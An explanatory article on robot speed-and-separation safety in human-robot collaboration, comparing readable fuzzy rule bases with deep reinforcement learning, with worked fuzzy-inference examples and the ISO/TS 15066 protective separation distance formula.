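# Readable rules for robot safety, as an alternative to deep reinforcement learning and as knowledge built into it

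## What decides how a robot behaves when a person comes close?

In human-robot collaboration, robots and people work in the same space with no fence between them. Factories and warehouses want this because robots are strong, precise and tireless, while people adapt better to unexpected situations. But a robot in the same aisle as a person can hit that person, so it needs a function that makes it slow down, turn or stop when someone is near. Engineers can write that function as readable rules. They can also train it by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from trial, error and reward, or build rules into such a learner.

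*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (Iucci, 2021) describes a typical case. A Turtlebot 2i, a small robot with two driven wheels, is crossing a simulated warehouse when a conveyor belt and a walking person come into its field of view. Its navigation software started with a map of little more than the walls, so the planned path doesn't account for the belt or the person. A laser scanner measures how far away they are, and the planner can work out a way round them. But the scanner's distance readings don't distinguish the belt, which will stay where it is, from the person, who may well have moved two seconds later.

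### From a list of hazards to a wheel speed

Inam and colleagues at Ericsson built the system that Iucci later extended. They based its structure on ISO 31000, a general risk management standard. The system has four steps: identify the hazards, analyse the scene, evaluate the risk and mitigate it.

Engineers identify hazards before any robot moves, using a method called hazard and operability analysis. They draw diagrams of the work, use them to derive the ways it could deviate from plan, and remove the deviations that are meaningless or redundant. Ruggeri (2021) points out in *Safety-Oriented Task Offloading for Human-Robot Collaboration* that this is the only step that does not run continually while the robot works. If the engineers overlook a hazard here, no later step is designed to handle it.

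A neural network first outlines and labels the objects in the camera image. Another program then arranges them in a scene graph, a data structure with one node per object and links that describe their relative positions. Each node records the object's type (static, moving or human) and details such as its distance.

The evaluation step gives every node a risk value from 0 to 4. In Iucci's example, the belt gets 0 and the person gets 2. Iucci says this middling value is probably due to the person standing still, although the same passage describes the person as walking. The step also draws three concentric safety zones around the robot, labelled critical, warning and safe. Their radii originally varied with the robot's speed, but Iucci fixed them, so that the critical zone ends at 0.295 m and the warning zone at 0.622 m. According to Ruggeri, the risk values come from a fuzzy rule system,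 in which conditions can hold to a degree. So even when a neural network does the mitigating, part of its input comes from rules.

Only the risk mitigation module acts on the wheels. It sits between the navigation software and the motors, and multiplies the speed that navigation commands by a speed scale. If navigation commands 0.5 m/s and the module outputs 0.4, the robot moves at 0.2 m/s. An output of 0 stops the robot, and an output of 1 leaves the command unchanged. The Ericsson design gave each wheel its own scale, so the pair [0.0, 0.4] holds the left wheel still while the right one turns at two fifths of the commanded speed, and the robot turns left. Iucci found that the trained module seldom scaled the two wheels differently, and replaced the pair with one scale for both wheels, with 12 settings from 0.0 to 1.4. Settings above 1 speed the robot up, so the module can add risk if it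 chooses badly. When no obstacle is within the zones, the module is inactive and navigation alone controls the robot.

Industrial practice is similar. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) defines a scaling function that takes the positions of robot and human and returns a number between 0, for a halt, and 1, for nominal speed. The function has one fixed value for each safety area, which the paper describes as similar to the typical implementation under ISO 10218-2, a safety standard for industrial robot systems. Such zones are easy to read, but according to *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), cycle times grow where people often enter the areas in which the robot must slow or stop. That paper keeps the safety logic unchanged and uses a deep-learning model to predict the slowdowns,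 so that the scheduler can pick tasks that avoid them.

None of this protects anyone if the robot's picture of the scene is out of date. Ruggeri reports that image processing takes almost 15 seconds on the Turtlebot's own computer, while the steps that follow take milliseconds. At its top commanded speed of 0.55 m/s, the robot would cover about 8 m in that time, but its depth sensing reaches only 3.5 m. Terra and colleagues, who built the mitigation module, proposed moving the image processing to a nearby server. In their tests of the module, they skipped image processing and read the scene graph directly from the simulator. The tests therefore show how the module performs with correct, up-to-date information about the scene, which it will not always have in a real warehouse.

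### Writing the rules or learning them

The module can use any method that maps a situation to a speed scale. In 2020, Terra and colleagues compared fuzzy rules with deep reinforcement learning in this module.

People write the rule base by hand. Each rule pairs conditions with an outcome, such as "if the obstacle is near and the robot is fast, then slow down sharply." Iucci regards the rules as self-explanatory but objects to the work of writing them. That work may explain why the fuzzy module considered only the nearest obstacle, while the learned one considered every obstacle in the field of view. With three distance labels for each of 12 directions, covering every combination would take 3¹², or 531,441, rules.

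A reinforcement learner starts without rules of this kind. Its designers supply a description of the situation (the **state**), a list of permitted moves (the **actions**) and a function that gives it a score after each action (the **reward**). In Iucci's module, the state consists of 17 numbers: the shortest distance to an obstacle in each of 12 sectors of the robot's view, the robot's forward and turning speeds, the highest risk value in sight and the radii of two zones. Each action is one of the 12 speed scales. The reward has five parts, which concern closeness to obstacles, collisions, whether the speed suits the risk, progress towards the goal, and whether the robot turns towards or away from the nearest obstacle.

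A **policy** is a function from states to actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The **Q-value** Q(s, a) is the discounted total that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Knowing the Q-values of the best policy is enough to recover that policy, because it picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

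Q-learning estimates these values from experience. After each step the algorithm moves its old estimate part of the way towards a new one:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the state that followed, the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The learner gathers experience by taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise taking the action with the highest current estimate. ε shrinks as training goes on.

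The simplest version keeps a table with one cell for every pair of state and action. The table would be far too large for the warehouse robot, because dividing each of its 17 inputs into only ten levels would give 10¹⁷ states. A **deep Q-network** replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. The designers can no longer look up a cell, and the robot's behavior near a person now depends on a large number of network weights, none of which means anything by itself.

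Designers choose the reward, but the behaviour it produces can surprise them. The Ericsson learner was excessively cautious, constantly choosing scales of 0.0 or 0.4. Iucci traced part of the problem to the safety zones, which shrank whenever the robot slowed down. A slow robot therefore seldom had an obstacle in its critical or warning zone, so training included few close encounters and the learner did not learn to tell them from harmless situations. Iucci made the zone radii constant and rewrote the reward function. If the caution had come from a written rule to go slowly everywhere, an engineer could have corrected it by deleting that rule.

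### Reading the model, or reading an account of it

A white-box model is one that people can read directly to see why it produced an output, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree. An engineer can find out why the robot slowed down by looking up the rule that applied. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training, usually because nobody can read the model directly.

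Iucci applied such a method, devised by Hayes and Shah, to the warehouse robot. It records the robot's states and actions, sorts them into categories such as "critical" and "fast", builds an approximate model of the behaviour from the statistics, and answers questions of the form "When do you …?" in English. To keep the number of categories manageable, Iucci described each state by the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle, and left out the obstacle's direction. The answers therefore could not show whether the network reacted differently to people on the robot's left.

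An error in the thesis illustrates how the explanations are separate from the model that drives the robot. The printed definition of one category attaches the sentence "the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone" to a test of whether the robot's speed is "Fast". This is probably a copying error in the text. If it had been in the program, the explanations would have been false but the robot would have driven exactly as before, whereas the same error in a rule base would have changed the driving.

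Iucci also accepts the common view that there is a readability-performance trade-off, according to which white-box models are easy to explain but perform worse because they are simpler, while post-hoc methods preserve the original model's performance but make satisfying explanations harder to obtain. This view is about models in general. Choosing one of a dozen speed scales is a small task, and only measurement can show whether the trade-off holds for it.

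### Readable, safe and certified

A robot that follows a readable rule can still injure someone. Suppose an engineer used Iucci's zone boundary to write the rule "if the nearest obstacle is more than 0.622 m away, keep the commanded speed." This may be good enough for the conveyor belt, since a robot moving at 0.55 m/s needs more than a second to cover that distance. But if a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the gap closes at 2.05 m/s and is gone in 0.3 seconds, which may be less time than the robot needs to sense, decide and brake. The rule doesn't account for the speed of approach. A reviewer can find this fault with simple arithmetic because the rule is readable, but readability doesn't protect people if nobody reviews the rule.

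Safety depends on what the whole robot does around people, so a policy that nobody can read may be safe, but this is hard to show. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project that the German research institute carried out for Hitachi. Its engineers used reinforcement learning to train a planner for a simulated robot arm, which had to move a workpiece while a worker entered the workspace. The training method gave no guarantee about the planner's output, so they wrapped the planner in a "safety envelope" of run-time checks and ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each measure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and the combination did better than any measure alone. The envelope also stopped the arm in some scenarios that it would have completed safely without the checks. The engineers counted completed tasks as well as collisions, because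 an arm that never moved would cause no collisions but finish no work.

Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) state in *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* that AI systems are still not trustworthy enough for safety-critical use without safeguards in the surrounding architecture. Their team also comes from Fraunhofer IKS and Hitachi, so this is hardly independent confirmation, though neither organisation has an obvious reason to understate what learned control can do.

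To certify a safety function, an assessor checks its hardware and development process against a standard, as well as its decision logic. NVIDIA, which sells computing platforms for this purpose, names IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 as foundational standards for robots and describes ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI, as still emerging. For the two-legged robot Digit, Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists a dedicated safety controller whose functions meet performance level d (a reliability grade in ISO 13849), an emergency stop button and fail-safe communication between devices. A fuzzy rule base that runs as an ordinary program on a Turtlebot has no such safety-rated support, however clear its rules are.

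European law will also affect how robots behave near people. A new machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and AI systems that serve as safety components of machinery may count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, according to OSHwiki, the EU workplace safety agency's online encyclopedia.

Robots that rely on learned control are only beginning to work outside enclosures. In July 2026, Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* described Agility's machines as still working inside Plexiglas at an auto-parts factory. By September, the company had unveiled the Digit 5, which is designed to work near people without barriers and has a software-based safety control that can make it stop or sit, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids from another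 maker, Apptronik, into its warehouses over four years, but the plan depends on successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

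## How does a fuzzy rule base turn sensor readings into a speed?

A rule such as "if the obstacle is near and the robot is fast, then slow down sharply" contains no numbers, but the scanner measures distance in metres and the motors need a definite speed. A fuzzy rule base converts sensor readings into a speed in four steps. It calculates the degree to which each condition holds, uses those degrees to determine how strongly each rule applies, combines the outcomes of the rules, and reduces the result to one number.

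### Sets without sharp edges

In ordinary mathematics, a distance either belongs to the set of near distances or it doesn't, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.45 m, an obstacle at 0.449 m is near and one at 0.451 m is not. In *Fuzzy Sets* (1965), the electrical engineer Lotfi Zadeh allowed an object to belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1. For the set of numbers much greater than 1, for example, he gave 5 a degree of 0.01, 10 a degree of 0.2, 100 a degree of 0.95 and 500 a degree of 1. Zadeh accepted that the choice of degrees was subjective, but once somebody has chosen the curve (the **membership function**), every number has exactly one degree.

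These degrees describe how well a word fits a measurement and are not probabilities. A distance of 0.51 m can count as "near" to degree 0.3 even if the scanner measured it perfectly. So a fuzzy rule base doesn't automatically allow for sensor error. The survey *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (Lee, 1990) recommends wide membership functions where measurements are noisy, because the output then changes less when a reading is slightly off.

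Take a small rule base, invented for illustration, with two inputs: the distance d to the nearest obstacle and the robot's own speed v. "Near" holds fully up to 0.3 m, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 0.6 m. "Slow" holds fully up to 0.2 m/s and falls to 0 at 0.4 m/s. On the sloping parts,

near(d) = (0.6 − d) / 0.3

slow(v) = (0.4 − v) / 0.2

"Far" is the complement of "near", and "fast" is the complement of "slow". Zadeh defined the degree of membership in a complement as 1 minus the degree of membership in the original set. When the obstacle is 0.51 m away and the robot is moving at 0.25 m/s, the obstacle is near to degree 0.3 and far to degree 0.7, and the robot is slow to degree 0.75 and fast to degree 0.25.

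### From four rules to one speed scale

Each rule in the example joins two conditions with "and". Zadeh's basic operation for "and" is the minimum, so a rule applies only as strongly as its weaker condition. This minimum is the rule's **firing strength**, and a rule fires when its strength is above 0.

| Rule | Degrees of the two conditions | Firing strength | Speed scale | Strength × scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
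| near and fast | 0.3 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| near and slow | 0.3 and 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| far and fast | 0.7 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| far and slow | 0.7 and 0.75 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.84 |

All four rules fire at once. The program combines them by taking an average of their speed scales, weighted by firing strength:

speed scale = Σ βᵢbᵢ / Σ βᵢ

Here βᵢ is the firing strength of rule i and bᵢ is its speed scale. The last column adds up to 1.16 and the strengths add up to 1.5, so the output is 1.16 / 1.5 ≈ 0.77. If the commanded navigation speed is 0.5 m/s, the robot moves at about 0.39 m/s.

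Many designers compute "and" by multiplying the two degrees instead of taking the minimum. The strengths then become 0.075, 0.225, 0.175 and 0.525, which add up to 1, and the output is 0.86. The robot moves at 0.43 m/s, about 10% faster with the same rules, because the stop rule has only 7.5% of the total weight under the product, compared with about 17% under the minimum. To work out the robot's speed, a reader therefore needs to know which operator the program uses as well as the four rules.

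Multiplying makes the rules easier to check. According to TU Delft's lecture notes, *Knowledge-Based Control Systems*, the weighted average is the same as ordinary interpolation between the rules' outputs when the designer uses the product and the membership functions have straight sides, overlap in pairs and add up to 1 everywhere. The example meets these conditions once it uses the product. Its rule base is then a table with two rows and two columns, and the program interpolates between the entries to find a speed scale.

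### Mamdani and Takagi-Sugeno rules

The outcomes in the example are plain numbers, but the first fuzzy controllers used words for both the conditions and the outcomes. Mamdani and Assilian, in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted 1999), converted a human operator's stated rules for running a model steam engine into an automatic controller. The controller performed far better than they had expected. In a **Mamdani** rule, the outcome is itself a fuzzy set, such as "low" in "if the obstacle is near and the robot is fast, then the speed scale is low."

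The program calculates firing strengths as before. It then cuts off the top of each rule's outcome set at that rule's strength, and lays the cut-off shapes over one another, keeping the highest value at each point:

μ(y) = max over all rules i of min(βᵢ, μᵢ(y))

Here y is a possible speed scale and μᵢ(y) is the degree to which y belongs to the outcome set of rule i. The result is a lumpy curve over all possible speed scales. Turning it into one number is called **defuzzification**, and the usual method is to find the curve's centre of gravity:

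speed scale = Σ μ(yⱼ)yⱼ / Σ μ(yⱼ)

where the yⱼ are evenly spaced points along the scale. TU Delft works through a burner whose heating power can be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 W. For a flow rate that is approximately "OK", the rules give these levels degrees of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1, and the centre of gravity is 72.12 W.

An operator can read and dispute every Mamdani rule without knowing any mathematics, but the output also depends on the shapes of the outcome sets, which don't appear in the rules' wording. Suppose a designer defines the outcome "stop" as a triangle that is highest at a scale of 0 and falls to zero at 0.3. The triangle's centre of gravity is at 0.1, so if the stop rule fires fully and no other rule fires, the robot still moves at a tenth of its commanded speed. A common remedy is to replace each outcome set with a single representative number before averaging, which gives the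 form in the worked example.

Takagi and Sugeno (1985), in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, kept fuzzy conditions but made each outcome a linear formula in the inputs. They tried the method on a water-cleaning process and on a converter in steel-making. For a robot, a **Takagi-Sugeno** rule has the form

if the obstacle is near and the robot is fast, then yᵢ = pᵢd + qᵢv + rᵢ

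where pᵢ, qᵢ and rᵢ are constants that belong to that rule. The program takes the weighted average of the yᵢ, exactly as it did with the plain numbers. If pᵢ and qᵢ are 0 in every rule, only the constants rᵢ remain, and the worked example is this special case.

Engineers value the formulas because they make it easier to prove that a controller is stable and to fit its constants to data. IEEE's *Takagi-Sugeno model* describes the form as retaining the interpretability of fuzzy rules, while the textbook chapter *Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Systems* calls it less intuitive than Mamdani's. For a safety function, the textbook's view is more convincing. For example, the rule "if the obstacle is near, then the speed scale is 2d − v", with d in metres and v in metres per second, gives 0.1 at 0.2 m and 0.3 m/s, which seems cautious. At 0.1 m and the same speed, it gives −0.1, which would run the wheels backwards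 unless the program replaces negative values with 0. A reader could easily miss this in a list of twenty such formulas. With constant outcomes, anyone can see the lowest and highest speed scales that the rules can produce, because a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers being averaged.

### Why a stop rule may not stop the robot

With the same four rules, suppose that the obstacle is at 0.2 m and the robot is moving at 0.3 m/s. The obstacle is fully near, so neither of the "far" rules fires. The robot is halfway between slow and fast, so the stop rule fires at 0.5 and the near-and-slow rule also fires at 0.5. The output is

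(0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.2

With a command of 0.5 m/s, the robot creeps towards the obstacle at 0.1 m/s.

A stop rule has a speed scale of 0, so it adds nothing to the top of the fraction and only enlarges the bottom. This lowers the output but never brings it to 0 while any rule with a positive speed scale is firing. For the same reason, adding a cautious rule can make the robot faster. Suppose a designer adds "if the obstacle is near and the aisle is narrow, then the speed scale is 0.4", and this rule also fires at 0.5. The output rises from 0.2 to 0.27, because the stop rule now has a third of the weight instead of half. *Application of Fuzzy Logic for Collaborative Robot Control* lists bell-shaped Gaussian curves, which never quite reach 0, among the most common membership functions. If all four labels had such curves, every rule would fire at least slightly at every reading,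 and the robot would never receive a speed scale of exactly 0.

The robot then behaves worse. As it slows down, "fast" stops being true and the stop rule stops firing. Below 0.2 m/s, only the near-and-slow rule fires, so the speed scale rises to 0.4 and the robot speeds up to 0.2 m/s. It stays at that speed and covers the remaining 0.2 m in about a second. Even a robot that arrives at 0.5 m/s, and at first gets a speed scale of 0, sets off again once it has stopped. The Ericsson learner had a related problem, in which the safety zones shrank whenever the robot slowed down. Here a designer can avoid the restart by giving the rules navigation's commanded speed instead of the robot's actual speed, because the command doesn't fall when the module brakes. But a command of 0.3 m/s would still give a speed scale of 0.2.

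TU Delft describes a similar failure in motor control. Two rules make the output rise roughly in proportion to the input. A third rule adds an exception that if the input is small, the output should not be small, because a weak current wastes energy without overcoming the motor's friction. With Mamdani rules and the centre of gravity, the controller still produced the small outputs the exception was meant to prevent, and the exception distorted the output elsewhere.

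This happens because a Mamdani rule adds outputs to the set of possible ones, so an exception cannot remove an output that another rule has added. The notes show an alternative based on fuzzy implication, in which each rule restricts the possible outputs and the program keeps only those that all the rules allow. With this method, the controller avoided the small outputs. But the outcome sets have to overlap in ways that are hard to arrange when there are several inputs, and the program generally needs more computation.

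A rule base can also choose one outcome instead of averaging several. *KoGuN* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2020), a method for building fuzzy rules into a reinforcement learner, averages the rules' outputs when an action is a continuous quantity. When the actions are separate options, it gives each option the strength of its strongest rule. If the warehouse robot always took the option with the highest strength, it would never mix a stop with a crawl. But at 0.2 m from an obstacle, slowing from 0.31 to 0.29 m/s would switch its speed scale from 0 to 0.4.

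The simplest repair is a **crisp override**, an ordinary rule with a sharp boundary that the program applies after the averaging:

if d ≤ 0.3 m, then speed scale = 0; otherwise, use the weighted average

No other rule can weaken this one, and it doesn't depend on how fast the robot is moving. *Application of Fuzzy Logic for Collaborative Robot Control* (2025) describes a similar stop in one mode of the specification ISO/TS 15066, in which the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops entirely if the person comes within a set distance. The same review lists smooth adjustment among the safety advantages of fuzzy logic. Smoothness is useful at a distance, but the averaging that produces it also keeps the example robot moving at 0.2 m.

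An override can also leave the robot stuck, because a speed scale of 0 prevents it from turning as well as driving forward. A robot that has stopped 0.25 m from a conveyor belt cannot leave without help. This may be why a designer would set the near-and-slow rule to 0.4. The override could apply only to people, since the scene graph labels each object's type, but then the stop would depend on a neural network recognising the person.

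### What a designer can check by hand

Lee calls a rule base complete if it can produce a proper action in every situation. The example has two labels for distance and two for speed, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, and each has a rule. Every further input multiplies the number of combinations, so checking that they all have rules soon becomes laborious.

If somebody deleted the near-and-slow rule, no rule would fire for a robot standing still 0.2 m from a person. The weighted average would then be 0 divided by 0, and the robot's behaviour would depend on how the programmer had handled that case. The robot might drive on if the program kept the last valid speed scale, so the default scale should be 0. If "near" ended at 0.6 m and "far" began at 0.7 m, no rule would fire between those distances either.

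A rule that barely fires can also set the speed as if it applied fully. If the only rule that fires has a strength of 0.02 and a speed scale of 1.2, the output is 0.024 / 0.02 = 1.2, because dividing by the total strength cancels out the weak match. Lee therefore suggests adding a rule wherever the best match falls below a level such as 0.5. The example rule base passes this test when a rule's strength is the minimum of its label degrees, because at least one label for each input always holds to degree 0.5 or more. Two rules fire at exactly 0.5 for the robot at 0.2 m, so good coverage didn't prevent the failure there.

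Contradictions are easy to miss because they don't produce an error message. If one engineer writes that near and fast means a scale of 0, and another writes that it means 0.8, the program outputs 0.4. Lee recommends checking for contradictions when rules come from human operators, since the operators may have had different goals. Identical conditions are easy to find by sorting the list. Overlapping conditions are harder to find. For example, "if the obstacle is near, stop" and "if the robot is slow, keep the commanded speed" look compatible, but when a slow robot is near a person, both fire fully and the output is 0.5. A designer can find such pairs by testing each rule with an input that fully meets its conditions and checking that the output matches the rule's outcome. Lee notes that interactions between rules can cause a mismatch, and in 1990 described this problem as not yet well understood.

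The last check is whether the speed scale ever rises as the distance shrinks. In the example, moving from far to near lowers the scale from 0.8 to 0 for a fast robot and from 1.2 to 0.4 for a slow one. If the program multiplies the degrees, these two comparisons are enough, because the scale is then interpolated between the table's values, which fall from far to near at both speeds.

With the minimum, the output can rise as the obstacle gets closer even if no scale in the rule table does. For example, a designer might let a slow robot keep its commanded speed at any distance, and give a fast robot a scale of 0.2 when the obstacle is far and 0 when it is near. At 0.38 m/s, the output then rises from 0.28 to 0.32 as the obstacle moves from 0.60 m to 0.57 m away. This happens because the near-and-slow rule, with a scale of 1, begins to fire as strongly as the stop rule, with a scale of 0, and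 their average of 0.5 pulls the output up. The original four rules don't have this fault at any fixed speed, but proving this takes some algebra.

A computer can do the work instead. Lee describes controllers that calculate their outputs in advance and store them in a table to save time while running. For distances up to 0.60 m in steps of 1 cm and speeds up to 0.55 m/s in steps of 0.01 m/s, such a table has 3,416 entries. A short program can search it for gaps and rises.

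Such a table still holds the robot's speed fixed, although the speed changes as soon as the module acts. For example, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s with an obstacle 0.45 m away gets a scale of 0.4 and slows to 0.2 m/s. When the obstacle is 0.40 m away, the robot counts as fully slow, so the scale rises to 0.67 and the robot speeds up to 0.33 m/s. To find this fault, the designer has to follow the robot through several steps, in a simulation or on paper.

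### Thresholds and chatter

Crisp thresholds like the override's are easier to read than fuzzy rules, and the reader doesn't need to know which operator stands for "and", but they make the speed jump at the boundary. Take the rule "if the obstacle is closer than 0.45 m, the speed scale is 0.4; otherwise it is 1.2". If a person walks beside the robot at about 0.45 m and the scanner's readings alternate between 0.44 and 0.46 m, a command of 0.5 m/s produces a target speed that switches between 0.2 and 0.6 m/s at every reading. This switching, which engineers call chatter, wears out the drive and makes the robot hard for the person to predict.

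With the fuzzy rules and a measured speed of 0.2 m/s, the same two readings give speed scales of 0.77 and 0.83, and target speeds of 0.39 and 0.41 m/s. A 2 cm error in distance now has a small effect because the output changes gradually between 0.3 and 0.6 m.

A designer can also prevent chatter without fuzzy logic, by using one threshold for slowing down and a larger one for speeding up again. For example, the robot could slow at 0.45 m and not return to full speed until the obstacle is 0.55 m away. The rule is still crisp, but small errors in the readings no longer switch it back and forth. The override needs two thresholds as well. At 0.3 m/s, the weighted average just outside 0.3 m is about 0.2, so with a single threshold, a robot at the edge of the stopping distance would alternate between moving slowly and stopping. If it stops at 0.3 m and starts again only beyond 0.4 m, it will stay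 still until the person has clearly moved away.

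## How are safety standards turned into rules?

In the example rule base, "near" was fully true up to 0.3 m and no longer true at all from 0.6 m, but nothing justified those two figures. A safety standard can provide better ones because it bases the distance on the speeds of the person and the robot and the time the robot needs to stop.

ISO/TS 15066 (2016) is a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It allows four arrangements: the robot can stand still while a person is in the shared space, a person can guide it by hand, it can adjust its speed to the person's distance, or it can touch the person within limits on force and pressure. The third, called **speed and separation monitoring**, is the easiest to write as rules about speed because it already has the form "if the person is this close, do that".

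### How far away must the person be?

The **protective separation distance** S is the least distance at which the robot can still stop before contact:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The reaction time T_r runs from when the person comes too close until the robot starts to brake, and the stopping time T_s runs from then until the robot stops. For example, a person might walk at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in another 0.3 s.

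| Term | What it measures | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| v_r T_r | how far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | how far the robot travels while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.12 m |
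| S | | 1.21 m |

If the speeds change during the stop, the specification replaces the products with integrals of speed over time.

More than half of the 1.21 m comes from the person's walking. Designers have to assume 1.6 m/s if they don't measure the person's speed. If they measure it and the person is standing still, the first term is zero and S falls to 0.57 m. But a person who starts walking at that moment can cover up to 0.64 m before the robot has stopped, so a designer who relies on measured speeds must allow for sudden movement.

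Every additional 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the required distance, because both the person and the robot keep moving. With the Turtlebot's image-processing delay of almost 15 seconds, the formula would require more than 32 m at top speed, about nine times the range of the robot's depth sensing.

### From the formula to a rule

The formula gives a distance for each speed, but a rule for the robot has to give a speed for each distance. Suppose the robot in the example always brakes equally hard. At a speed of v metres per second, it then stops in 0.3v seconds and travels 0.15v² metres while braking, and the formula becomes

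S = 0.48 + 0.58v + 0.15v²

This gives a minimum distance of 1.21 m at full speed, 1.00 m at 0.75 m/s, 0.81 m at 0.5 m/s and 0.64 m at 0.25 m/s. A designer can write these results as crisp rules: stop if the person is closer than 0.64 m, keep to 0.25 m/s if the person is closer than 0.81 m, and so on, up to full speed at 1.21 m or more.

Two fuzzy rules can replace the whole list. "Near" is fully true up to 0.5 m and falls linearly to 0 at 1.21 m, and "far" is its complement. The rules are "if the person is near, the speed scale is 0" and "if the person is far, the speed scale is 1". At 0.86 m, their weighted average is about 0.5, so the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, for which the formula requires only 0.81 m. Between 0.5 m and 1.21 m, the robot never moves faster than the formula allows, because the rules raise speed linearly with distance, while the required distance grows more than linearly with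 speed. With the old limit of 0.6 m for "near", this robot would have run at full speed at a distance where the formula allows about 0.2 m/s.

The robot needs time to reach these target speeds. The person and robot can close the 0.71 m between "fully far" and "fully near" in less than 0.3 s, but the robot needs 0.4 s to react and stop. The program therefore also needs a crisp check that triggers a full stop whenever the measured distance is less than S at the robot's actual speed.

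### A fuzzy system that shortens the distance

Fuzzy rules can also change S itself. *A Multimodal Workspace Monitoring and Control System for Human-Robot Collaborative Workcells* (Lettera, 2024) describes a system that does this for industrial arms. A depth camera and a thermal camera monitor the workspace, a neural network detects the people, and a program finds the closest pair of points on the person and the robot.

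Lettera's complaint about the standard calculation was that it uses the size of each speed and ignores whether the two are approaching or separating. The robot therefore slows down for somebody who is walking away. The remedy was a factor α between 0 and 1 that shrinks the terms for movement:

S = α[v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r] + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Five Mamdani rules set α from three inputs: how fast the distance is changing, whether the person and robot are moving in the same or opposite directions, and the temperature of the person's closest point.

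| Distance | Directions of travel | Closest point at skin temperature? | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| shrinking | any | either | high |
| growing | opposite | either | small |
| growing | same | either | medium |
| any | any | yes | high |
| any | any | no | small |

The robot stops if the person is closer than S and runs at full speed beyond 2S. Between S and 2S, a smooth curve sets the speed scale. In the worked example, the terms multiplied by α add up to 0.74 m and the other terms to 0.47 m, so S is 1.21 m when α is 1 and 0.84 m when α is 0.5.

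The temperature rules are meant to let the robot work faster when the closest thing to it is a tool in the person's hand. In one laboratory run, the worker took notes on a notepad that the thermal camera measured at about 28 °C, against about 35 °C for skin, and α fell. But a notepad keeps the hand only a few centimetres farther from the robot, and an α of 0.5 would cut the distance in the worked example by 37 cm. If the worker walks towards the robot with the notepad in front, the first rule gives a high α and the last a small one, and the program averages them, as it did with the stop and crawl rules. In Lettera's later factory test, the worker had to wear a helmet and gloves, whose surfaces are probably cooler than skin, so the rules could also treat a head as a tool.

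Even when a bare hand approaches directly, the result is slightly less than the full distance, because the centre of gravity of the "high" set is below 1, just as the centre of gravity of the "stop" set was above 0. With an α of 0.9, the example distance would be 1.14 m instead of 1.21 m. A designer could avoid these problems by keeping the formula and setting the person's speed to 0 only when the person is clearly walking away.

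Lettera compared an earlier version of the fuzzy rules, without the temperature input, with the standard calculation on a Yaskawa arm in a workspace of about 4 by 2 m. The worker was closer to the arm than the standard distance for almost the whole task, so the standard calculation would have stopped the arm often. With the fuzzy rules, the arm mostly slowed down and kept working. In the factory test, at a plant of the aerospace company Leonardo, a robot inspected one part of an aircraft panel while a worker dismantled another. The robot came to a complete stop only briefly, and Lettera's plots show that a fixed standard distance would have stopped it for much longer.

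Both comparisons rest on single runs, and Lettera reports no figure for the time saved by the rules. The baseline also didn't use the measured speeds, so some of the improvement may come from measuring them rather than from the fuzzy rules. A third run, with measured speeds but α fixed at 1, would have separated the two effects. The thesis does estimate that a fully automated work cycle would cut the 15 hours of manual assembly by about 40%, and that letting people and robots work at the same time would raise this to 48%. The increase is simulated and comes from sharing the cell, whichever method sets the speed.

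### From a list of hazards to rules

A hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), like the one behind the Ericsson system, can identify relevant quantities that a formula leaves out. Analysts combine the quantities in each step of the work with guide words such as "more", "less", "late" and "reverse". For the warehouse robot, "less" applied to distance gives "the person is closer than planned", which leads to the familiar rule about near obstacles and fast robots. "Late" applied to the scene data gives "the robot is acting on an old picture", which leads to a rule that a distance formula would not suggest: "if the scene data are old, then stop." The designer then has to decide what counts as "old", and can again use the separation distance, because the age of the data is part of the reaction time.

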